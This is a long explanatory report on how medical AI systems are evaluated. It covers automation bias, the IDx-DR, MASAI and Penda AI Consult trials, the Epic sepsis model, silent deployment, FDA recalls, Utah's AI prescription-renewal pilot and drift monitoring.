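Some researchers attribute these failures to poor training. Qazi (2026), in *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, credits a course in AI literacy with raising diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 percentage points. But all 60 doctors in that trial took the course, according to *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the course from that of the model. The doctors in the planted-error trial were also trained and still missed errors. Practice may not be enough either. In experiments reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), an AI system wrongly labelled fictitious patients as more or less sensitive to a treatment. Physicians gave the treatment and saw results that contradicted the labels, but they struggled to learn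 that the labels were wrong.

Changing what the clinician sees has better support. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained doctors assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on how three models from different families rated the advice. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because the warning came from other models, it will tend to fail when all of them make the same mistake. A green light on a wrong answer could also make doctors more likely to accept it.

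Chanda and colleagues found that kind of harm with citations. When a physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of CORA's sources seemed to support it, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These physicians had written down their own answer first, a common suggestion for preventing automation bias, and it did not protect them. (Showing clinicians the system's reasons does not reliably help either.)

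A hospital could also have clinicians review fewer cases more carefully. Suppose a system makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and a clinician who checks every case catches a third of them, or about 17. If a second model picks out 200 cases that contain 40 of the errors, the clinician has five times as long for each case, and one in five is wrong, which makes it easier to stay alert. If the clinician caught 60% of those errors, that would remove 24. However, no clinician would check the other 800 cases, which contain the remaining ten errors. The system would be acting autonomously in those cases, so it would need the evidence required for autonomous use.

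Clinicians may defer less to AI in ordinary work than in experiments. In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's report from the notes of doctors who didn't. That suggests the doctors weren't copying the report, but it doesn't show whether they would have noticed a mistake in it.

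A hospital can measure how many errors its own reviewers catch by putting known errors into its review queue, as long as it removes them before they reach a patient. Airports test baggage screeners the same way, by inserting images of weapons among the scans of ordinary bags. After 200 planted errors, the hospital would have a usable estimate of its catch rate, and it could count separately the errors that would have seriously harmed someone.

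## Trials in live patient care

Researchers have to run a trial in live care to find out how an AI system affects patients' health. They use the system with real patients, usually deciding at random who gets it, and compare the results with ordinary care. Counting the errors that clinicians catch and miss when they check the system's output does not measure whether patients end up healthier. In live care, patients also have problems that test scenarios did not include, and busy staff may ignore the software.

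Trials can measure what clinicians do (process measures), such as whether they record the right diagnosis, or what happens to patients (patient outcomes), such as whether they recover. Process measures are quicker to collect, but they matter only if improving them makes patients healthier.

### An eye test without an eye doctor

In 2018 IDx-DR, software that screens for diabetic eye disease, became the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA authorised in any field of medicine. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind that decision. At ten primary care practices, ordinary staff with four hours of training photographed the eyes of 900 people with diabetes and no known eye disease. Expert photographers also took more detailed images, which a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded to establish who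 had the disease.

The developers locked the software before the trial, and the researchers discussed the targets with the FDA in advance. The system had to reach 85% sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it flags) and 82.5% specificity (the share of people without it whom it clears). Its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity was 90.7%. Among the 819 people with complete results, it flagged 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease, and 37 of the 38 whose sight was threatened.

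Both figures exceeded their targets, but the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be below the 85% target. Forty people also had no completed grading from the reading centre. If the software was wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would be 80.7%.

A nearly identical system had detected 97% of people with the disease in a laboratory dataset. A clinic relying on that figure would have expected the software to miss three in every 100 people with the disease, but in the trial it missed about 13. Part of the drop comes from the trial's stricter standard. Its reading centre graded images that covered more than twice as much of the retina as the software's, whereas the laboratory experts had graded the same images as the software. Abràmoff and colleagues also attribute the drop to poorer photographs from newly trained staff and a less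 selected group of patients.

The trial measured accuracy but did not track patients' eyesight. This matters less than it might seem to, because doctors already have good evidence that finding and treating this disease early prevents blindness, so an accurate test should save sight if the people it flags get treatment. Ordinary care was also poor. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as they should, and in earlier studies ophthalmologists' examinations had a sensitivity of 33% to 73% by the same standard.

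### Breast screening in Sweden

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish breast screening. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could safely reduce that work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, with the AI marking suspicious areas. A radiologist still looked at every image, so the trial tested supervised use of AI.

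An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, summarises the trial's earlier results. Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% less reading. Finding more cancers does not prove a benefit, because some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Many of these are cancers radiologists missed.

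In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (*Lancet*, January 2026), Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). They had set a non-inferiority margin of 20%. AI-supported reading met it, because the upper end of the confidence interval is 18% more interval cancers. Science Media Centre Spain told journalists in *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) that AI had "achieved a 12% reduction" in these cancers. The trial doesn't establish a reduction, because the interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more.

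The sensitivity of screening, here the share of all cancers that it found, rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with no increase in false alarms. Most of the rise came from extra cancers found at screening. With AI, radiologists found 1.4 more per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer turned up in the following two years. The other 1.2 were presumably cancers that would have been found at the next screening, later, or never. The European panel is optimistic about them because most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Only longer follow-up can show whether finding them early saves lives.

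There is stronger evidence that AI saves radiologists time without many more cancers being missed, but it comes from one country, one AI product and one type of mammography machine, as the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez told Science Media Centre Spain. The participating radiologists had moderate to high experience.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Eye and breast screening each involve one question about one kind of image. AI is much harder to test in primary care, because a clinician may see a baby with a fever and then an adult with chest pain. The most complete evidence on generative AI in primary care comes from Penda Health, a company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi and nearly half a million patient visits a year. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training followed by a supervised internship.

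In 2024 Penda gave its clinicians a button that asked a language model for advice, but they used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda then rebuilt the tool, called AI Consult, to run in the background. Whenever a clinician finishes a section of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, OpenAI's GPT-4o checks the record so far. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can ignore. A red alert appears in a pop-up window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though the clinician still makes every decision.

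*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the launch. Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of its clinicians, and the researchers compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 of these visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. Those figures imply that clinicians without the tool made a diagnostic error in about a third of visits and a treatment error in more than half.

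This result required more than installing the software. According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), clinicians often ignored red alerts during the first month. Between 35% and 40% of their visits ended with a serious concern unresolved, about the same share as for clinicians who never saw the alerts. Penda then tracked how each clinician responded, offered coaching and had colleagues explain the tool. The share fell to 20% for clinicians with AI and stayed near 40% for the others. A hospital that bought the same software but skipped the coaching should expect a smaller benefit.

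Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they had not improved, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges*, Sofi reports two deaths that clinicians might have prevented by following the AI's alerts. In one case, the clinician had ignored several red alerts.

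OpenAI helped pay for the study, and several of its employees were co-authors, so using outside physicians as raters was a good safeguard. Korom and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate the visits. Its ratings showed 22% fewer treatment errors with AI, while the physicians' ratings showed 13% fewer. A cheaper study with only an AI grader would have reported a much larger benefit.

### The randomised trial of AI Consult

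Penda and its partners then ran a trial designed around patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. They randomised the 103 clinical officers instead of the patients, because an officer who learned something from the AI in one visit could still apply it in the next. Neither the patients nor the staff who telephoned them 3 and 14 days later knew which group the patients were in.

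The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Six Kenyan family physicians judged the possible failures without knowing which clinicians had used AI.

Treatment failed slightly more often in the AI Consult group (102 of 4,693 patients, 2.2%) than in the control group (94 of 4,654, 2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

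This can happen because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the control group, and another had 90 and 585. Suppose, with invented numbers, that failures are more common at clinic A than at clinic B, and that most patients at A see a clinician with AI:

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
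| Clinic B | 4 of 400 (1.0%) | 15 of 1,000 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 34 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 31 of 1,400 (2.2%) |

The AI group does better at each clinic but worse overall. In the real trial, the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI, although each was very uncertain. The adjusted result is therefore the better guide, but it deserves less confidence because adjustment changed the direction of the finding.

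Agweyu and colleagues estimate that AI Consult prevents about five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to one more. Preventing 13 would be a large benefit, since only about 20 patients in 1,000 have a treatment failure. One extra failure per 1,000 would add only a small risk for any one patient, but it would mean nearly 500 more failures a year across Penda's clinics. The trial can't distinguish between these possibilities because the researchers planned it to detect a drop in the failure rate from 2% to 1%.

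The researchers describe the tool as safe, and reviewers attributed none of the serious events to it. But the trial provides very little evidence about the worst outcomes. Fourteen patients in the AI group died or were admitted to hospital, compared with 17 in the control group. The interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.30 to 1.94, which includes nearly twice the odds of death or hospital admission in the AI group. The researchers acknowledge that they had set no non-inferiority margin and that the data provide little information about rare harms.

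The results for quality of care were much clearer. The six physicians also rated the notes from 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for diagnosis or treatment plan were about 70% higher with AI. But the researchers found no clear improvement in what clinicians did for particular conditions. For example, clinicians in both groups gave antibiotics to more than three-quarters of patients with a high fever and diagnosed high blood pressure about equally often. AI Consult did lower spending on antibiotics by 15 cents per patient, more than the four cents per patient that GPT-4o cost.

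### A check by doctors who saw the same patients

A rater who has only the notes cannot tell whether the clinician missed something or wrote down something false. AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill gaps in their notes, so it could improve the ratings more than the care. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested this at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed.

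Community health workers saw 660 patients, wrote a care plan for each and revised it after reading a language model's comments. A physician at the clinic then examined each patient independently and gave the actual treatment, so the AI's advice never affected anyone's care. Afterwards the physician rated the original and revised plans without being told which was which. A software error spoiled the blinding for the early patients, so the ratings come from about 450 later ones. The researchers also offered patients with relevant symptoms laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia.

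After seeing the AI's advice, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and in 95% of visits they said that the AI had helped them give better care. The physicians who had examined the patients found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the AI lowered that by 0.9 percentage points, which is well within the range of chance. It did reduce the share of plans that left out a needed drug, from about 38% to 36%.

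Three academic physicians then reviewed the notes for 59 of these patients, two per case. They judged that the AI had cut the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The physicians who had met the same patients put the improvement at 4 points, which could be due to chance. The researchers had picked these cases because the first ratings were extreme, so the figures don't apply to patients in general. But they show how much the result can depend on who is judging.

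Much of the disagreement was about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the academics valued the AI's extra treatment more than the clinic's physicians did. The academics had more training and may have been right about the long-term risk, but the clinic's physicians may have known that a patient was unlikely to keep taking the tablets.

Laboratory tests, which don't depend on anyone's opinion of the notes, also showed little benefit. The revised plans included fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more tests for anaemia and urinary infection, nearly all of which were negative. Of the 27 anaemia tests health workers added at the AI's prompting, one was positive. When the researchers screened patients more broadly, about 11% had anaemia, so the AI was not picking out the right people to test.

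The physicians were an imperfect standard, since they also failed to order tests for most of the patients with anaemia or urinary infections. The health workers knew their plans would not be used, which may have made them less careful. Even so, the Nigerian result is a good reason to discount the Kenyan panel's ratings, because that panel also worked from notes.

### Why better decisions may not lead to better outcomes

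AI Consult could have improved care in the Kenyan trial without producing a detectable drop in treatment failures. Most people who visit a primary care clinic have something that will clear up anyway, as Alastair Denniston, a co-author of the trial, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Korom and colleagues found about 55 fewer diagnostic errors per 1,000 visits. If one in 20 of these errors leads to a treatment failure within two weeks, the tool would prevent about three failures per 1,000 patients, far too few for the trial to detect.

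Fourteen days is also too short for some benefits to show. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy whom the clinical officer Vyonne Njeri would have sent home with a cold. AI Consult prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed that he had been born with a heart defect. If she had sent him home and his cold had cleared up, a telephone call two weeks later might well have recorded a success.

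Clinicians also failed to act on good advice. The panel in the randomised trial examined 1,000 red alerts and judged the AI's advice safe and appropriate in 92% of them and at least somewhat unsafe in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel judged the clinicians' choice unjustified in 72% of cases. The bigger problem in Nairobi was that clinicians used too little of the AI's advice, whereas in experiments with planted errors they tend to trust AI too much.

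In Kano, by contrast, much of the advice was unhelpful. Abaluck and colleagues used GPT-5 to compare each recommendation with the physician's decision. Only 53% would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's, and 35% would have moved it further away. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and 58% of those were improvements by this measure, barely more than if they had chosen at random. The AI had only the health worker's description of the patient, which may have left out important symptoms. But giving it the physician's description instead improved its advice only a little, mainly on laboratory tests.

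These explanations call for different remedies. Coaching clinicians to follow the AI's advice helps if they are ignoring good advice, but does harm if the advice is bad. A larger trial helps only if there is a benefit to find. Bilal Mateen, the senior author of the Kenyan trial, told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Penda sees that many patients in about four months, but it has only about 100 clinicians, and each additional patient seen by the same clinician adds less information. A trial of that size would therefore probably need other clinic networks too.

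Trials in primary care can show better outcomes. Abaluck and colleagues cite a large randomised trial by Okeke (2023), in which adding one physician to a public clinic in Nigeria improved both the quality of care and patients' health. An extra doctor is a much bigger change than an extra opinion, but the comparison is fair if companies want to claim that software can do a doctor's work.

Researchers can also choose process measures that other studies have already linked to health, as in the IDx-DR trial. Studies have not linked a panel's opinion of the notes to health, but a trial of AI Consult could measure patients' blood pressure after six months, since lowering high blood pressure prevents strokes.

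### When the model changes before the results arrive

Developers often object that trials are too slow for AI. Korom and colleagues' study used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and Agweyu and colleagues' later trial used one from May 2025. By the time the later trial appeared in June 2026, OpenAI had released several newer models. Agweyu and colleagues accept that newer models will probably reason better and call their findings a "temporal benchmark" rather than a fixed measure of what AI can do.

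However, most of that delay came after the last patient had enrolled. Enrolment took 12 weeks. The journal received the paper five months after enrolment ended and published it six months later. Researchers could cut the delay considerably by releasing results as soon as they have checked them. MASAI, by contrast, needs at least two years because its researchers must count the cancers that appear over that period.

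Some of a trial's findings also still apply after the model is replaced. A new version of GPT will not change how many patients get better without help, and clinicians who ignored one model's alerts may ignore the next one's. OpenAI wrote of the Penda project that "Model performance is no longer the limiting factor." If that is true, a better model would not have changed the result much, and the trial is less out of date than it looks. The Nigerian study gives some reason to doubt OpenAI's claim, since much of the AI's advice there was poor.

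A hospital also cannot assume that an update will improve the outcome it cares about. The MASAI trial used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared that version with version 2.1 on past Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. But it did not improve on interval cancers, which appear between screenings, giving its highest score to 44.5% of them, compared with 45.0% for the older version.

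Agweyu and colleagues plan to release the anonymised notes from the 2,000 visits their panel reviewed, with the AI's advice and the patients' outcomes. Testers could then compare a new model with GPT-4o before Penda switched to it. This would catch many faults with little effort, but it would not show how clinicians respond to the new advice, and their responses were a large part of the problem in Nairobi.

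Another option is to test each update in a small trial. Penda introduced AI Consult to a random half of its clinicians as part of its ordinary quality work. It could introduce a new model the same way, leaving the other half on the old one for a few weeks. Each comparison would be too small to detect rare harms, so the clinics would still have to monitor the system in ordinary use. Penda could also keep a few clinicians without AI to guard against biocreep over a series of updates.

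## Evidence from systems already in use

A system in ordinary use keeps producing results after trials end. Its record can eventually reveal harms too rare for a trial to detect, but only if someone compares the system's outputs with what happened to patients. Hundreds of US hospitals were already using one tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when outside researchers published what they described as its first independent test.

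### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, which makes software for hospital records, built a model that scores each inpatient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that Epic documented an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

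Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. Their published figures give these counts for the threshold the hospital used, which was within the range Epic suggested:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
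| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |

The model raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays and caught 843 cases of sepsis, or about one for every eight stays with alerts. It missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. The same number of stays picked at random would have included about 460 cases. Doctors had also spotted most of the 843 cases. Only 183 of those patients had not received antibiotics in time, so an alert could have improved treatment in about one in 38 of the stays with alerts.

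Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, while the Michigan researchers used criteria from Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis isn't wrong, but that billing codes alone define sepsis too imprecisely to be useful to hospitals or patients. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study.

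The researchers also left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened, according to *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* (Becker's Hospital Review). A doctor might suspect sepsis at noon and order antibiotics, and the model's score might pass the threshold at two o'clock. If evaluators count scores from the whole stay, that alert is a success, although the doctor already suspected sepsis. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect at the same hospital. The model's AUC was 0.87 with scores from the whole stay but only 0.53 with scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, so much of its apparent skill came from data that reflected the doctors' own suspicions.

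Distribution shift may explain some of the gap in the Michigan result, which people often cite as an example of it because Epic had developed the model on patients from other hospitals. But the differences in definition and timing could explain much of the gap, and the study cannot separate these effects. The pandemic provides a clearer example, because the patients changed while the software stayed the same. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports a surge in sepsis alerts when the first COVID-19 patients arrived. The disease causes fever and fast breathing, which are also signs of sepsis. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020.

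Epic has since revised the model. *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* (STAT, 2022) reports that the company changed its definition of sepsis and began advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. The 2021 figures come from the earlier version. A hospital that trains the model on its own patients has a version nobody else has tested, so it needs performance figures for that version.

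### Silent deployment

A hospital can get those figures through silent deployment, in which it runs the system on live patient data but hides the output from the staff giving care. For a sepsis model, this would work as follows:

1. The hospital connects a fixed version of the model to its live records and stores every score with the time.
2. Before looking at any results, it decides what counts as sepsis and how early an alert must come to be useful, such as before a doctor orders antibiotics.
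3. Reviewers who haven't seen the scores work out from the records which patients had sepsis. They check patients with low scores as well as high ones, since otherwise they would never find the missed cases.
4. The hospital compares the scores with the reviewers' findings, separately for important groups of patients, and counts how many alerts each ward would have received per day.
5. It then chooses a threshold, asks for changes or rejects the model.

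The Michigan study came close to this, because the hospital calculated scores for every adult inpatient but showed alerts on only two units. With about 240 cases of sepsis a month, the hospital could have estimated after one month of silent running that the model caught 33% of cases, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 27% to 39%. That would have been enough to show that the model missed most cases. A silent run can also expose technical faults that never arise in tidy research data, such as laboratory results that reach the model hours late.

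Accuracy is also easier to measure before anyone acts on a model's output. Suppose 100 patients will develop sepsis unless staff intervene, and a model flags 50 of them. If staff respond to the alerts and prevent 20 of those cases, the records will show 80 cases of sepsis, of which the model flagged 30. Its sensitivity will seem to have dropped from 50% to 38%, and the 20 patients whose sepsis was prevented will look like false alarms.

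Because clinicians don't see the system's output during a silent run, the run cannot show whether the system improves care. In Nairobi, clinicians often failed to act on good advice, and a silent run would have missed this. It also can't measure automation bias or the time staff lose to false alarms. Chatbots are even harder to test silently, because a patient's next message depends on the chatbot's last one. A developer can feed a chatbot transcripts of doctors' conversations with patients, but this tests only the conclusions it draws from answers to the doctors' questions.

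### Recalls and incident reports

Regulators also collect evidence from use, mostly about products that have gone wrong. Devices often enter use with little published evidence. Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (2024), in *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated*, looked for published clinical validation of 521 AI devices that the FDA had authorised. They found none for 226 (43%) and randomised trials for only 22. Companies may have given the FDA unpublished data, but hospitals cannot check it.

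Researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale counted 182 recalls of 60 AI devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. A trial in a few clinics might have caught many of the faults that surface this quickly. However, a recall may be only a software correction, and faults are more likely to be found in widely used devices, so a device with no recalls may be safe or may just be rarely used.

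Incident reports have a bigger gap. US rules require manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them, and hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries. Doctors and patients can choose to report. All these reports depend on somebody suspecting the device, and AI may give them little reason to. When the Epic model missed a patient, nothing appeared on the screen. Researchers found the 1,709 missed cases by reviewing every patient's records, including those of patients with no alert.

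Other AI errors go unrecorded or unconfirmed for different reasons. If a doctor accepts wrong advice, the notes record it as the doctor's decision. A patient whose cancer the software missed may learn of it a year later at another hospital. A generative system that gave a wrong answer may give the right one when an investigator repeats the question. Many tools also fall outside the FDA's oversight, so nobody has to report their errors.

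Suppose a product seriously harms one patient in 10,000 and clinicians use it on two million patients a year. It seriously harms 200 people a year. If staff suspect the software in a tenth of those cases and report a fifth of their suspicions, the FDA receives four reports. The FDA doesn't know how often clinicians used the product, so it can't calculate a rate from them. Incident reports can reveal a particular fault, but a low count is very weak evidence of safety.

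### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is collecting evidence on an AI system while reducing supervision of it in stages. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot in which Doctronic, a telehealth company, uses AI to renew prescriptions. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws technically don't allow this, but Utah officials waived the requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

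A patient proves their identity and photographs a pill bottle or an old prescription label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed drugs, and the patient answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies and new illnesses. The system then either approves a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose.

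The main evidence available before Doctronic's AI began renewing prescriptions in Utah came from the company itself. Its proposal, included in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), cited a study of 500 urgent care consultations in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Both of the company's founders co-wrote the study. One of them, Adam Oskowitz, called the AI "infinitely safer than a human doctor", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

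The study can't support that claim. Urgent care mostly involves new complaints, whereas a renewal depends on whether a long-term drug is still working and safe. The study also used the clinicians' plans as the standard, so the AI could match the clinicians but not outperform them. The AI and the clinicians disagreed on the main diagnosis in 19% of cases (95 patients), yet their treatments differed in only four cases. Either most of the disagreements were trivial, or the researchers counted treatments as matching when they were only very loosely similar.

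The agreement lists 192 drugs and supplements, including blood pressure tablets, statins, antidepressants and contraceptives, but leaves out controlled substances and injections. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that the list also excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors adjust by blood test. In the same memo, the office also proposes blood tests for patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic already on the list.

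Physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy, and every renewal for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. From then on, they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. If there were no serious errors among the first 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2% by the rule of three. If there were none among all 1,250, it could be as high as 0.24%. The first stage can show almost nothing about the riskier drugs, because 250 patients spread evenly over the list would be fewer than two per drug. Becker's Hospital Review gives the threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would be a much better test, but the agreement sets it at 250 patients. The agreement requires the company to take certain measurements at each stage, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no passing score.

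#### What the pilot has found

After five months, the AI had recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. For every 1,000 requests, the published percentages work out as follows:

| | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 (wanted more information) |
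| AI passed the case on | 193 | 87 (thought the AI overcautious) |

If the AI had been working alone, 65 patients in 1,000 would have received a renewal that a physician wanted to look into further. Those were 9% of the renewals it recommended, compared with a 0.8% mismatch in the company's study. The two percentages measure different things, but anyone who had used the company's figure to predict the 9% would have been badly wrong.

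A physician's request for a blood test does not show that a prescription was dangerous. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in an update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that nobody had reported a serious incident and that the company had rated the disagreements it analysed as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. Outside testers who attacked the system had found possible vulnerabilities, though the state thought ordinary users were unlikely to come to harm. The state did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot benefits patients.

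Agreement between the AI and the physicians is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the physicians judged each case on information the AI had gathered. If a patient doesn't mention a new kidney disease, both may approve the same unsafe renewal. Surescripts wouldn't reveal the disease, since it shows which drugs a patient collected but not test results or diagnoses. The state considered requiring Doctronic to obtain full medical records or offer a free telehealth appointment before renewing anything. It decided to require only that Doctronic recommend these steps, partly because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and might lose access to the service.

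In its memo, the state defends that choice by comparing the AI with current care. Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills from dispensing records alone, and busy clinics often approve renewals without much review. The comparison is reasonable, but the state concedes that pharmacists may know the patient and that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot covers. Patients who run out of tablets also come to harm, so the strongest evidence for the pilot would be that people who would otherwise have stopped treatment now continue it, which a count of approvals can't show.

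#### The dispute with the medical board

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter on 20 April asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it went live, and argued that each renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) states that medical professionals had vetted the system and that a physician was reviewing every renewal. This defends the first stage well, but the board objected mainly to the later stages.

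Two weeks later the state's AI office accepted some of the criticism. It proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the list and requiring screening questions and regular physician visits for patients on certain blood thinners. It also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. Doctronic had also obtained malpractice insurance for the AI, so patients might not know who would pay for a mistake.

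The original agreement ran for 12 months from October 2025, with one possible extension of up to a year. In early November 2026, HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reported that Utah had kept the program but dropped two drugs. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state has also approved three more healthcare pilots and brought in outside evaluators. One of the new companies, August AI, will also renew prescriptions, with a list that ranks drugs by risk. Another, Nolla Health, goes further than Doctronic because its AI chooses new prescriptions, but only from eight topical acne treatments. A physician chosen by the licensing board will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions, which gives the board a say it lacked with Doctronic before the AI works alone.

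### Monitoring a system over time

Once physicians stop checking every case, a hospital or regulator needs other ways to notice that a system has got worse. The most direct way is for clinicians to review a random sample of cases. Suppose a service issues 2,000 prescription renewals a month, one in 500 is seriously wrong, and physicians check 5% of them. There is an 82% chance that the 100 cases reviewed in a month include no serious error. Over a year the reviewers would probably see at least one, but by then the service would have issued about 48 seriously wrong renewals. Reviewers will find more errors for the same effort if they also pick cases likely to contain them, such as patients on blood thinners or those who went to hospital soon after a renewal. They should keep the two samples separate, because only the random one can be used to estimate the overall error rate.

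Drift alarms work faster because they don't need a clinician's judgment. The software tracks figures such as patients' average age, the share of missing test results or the share of requests it approves, and raises an alarm when one changes more than chance would explain. If a system normally approves 72% of 1,000 monthly requests, chance alone will almost always keep the figure between about 68% and 76%. A drop to 60% would set off the alarm, and staff would investigate. The cause might be a fault in the software, a broken data feed or a different group of patients, as when COVID-19 set off the sepsis alerts. An alarm can also fail to go off when care gets worse. If a system starts approving 50 unsafe renewals a month that it used to refuse, and refusing 50 safe ones that it used to approve, its approval rate stays the same.

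Running the same benchmark every week helps tell these causes apart. Because the cases never change, a drop in the score larger than the system's normal variation means the system has changed. If the alarms go off while the score stays steady, the patients or the data have probably changed.

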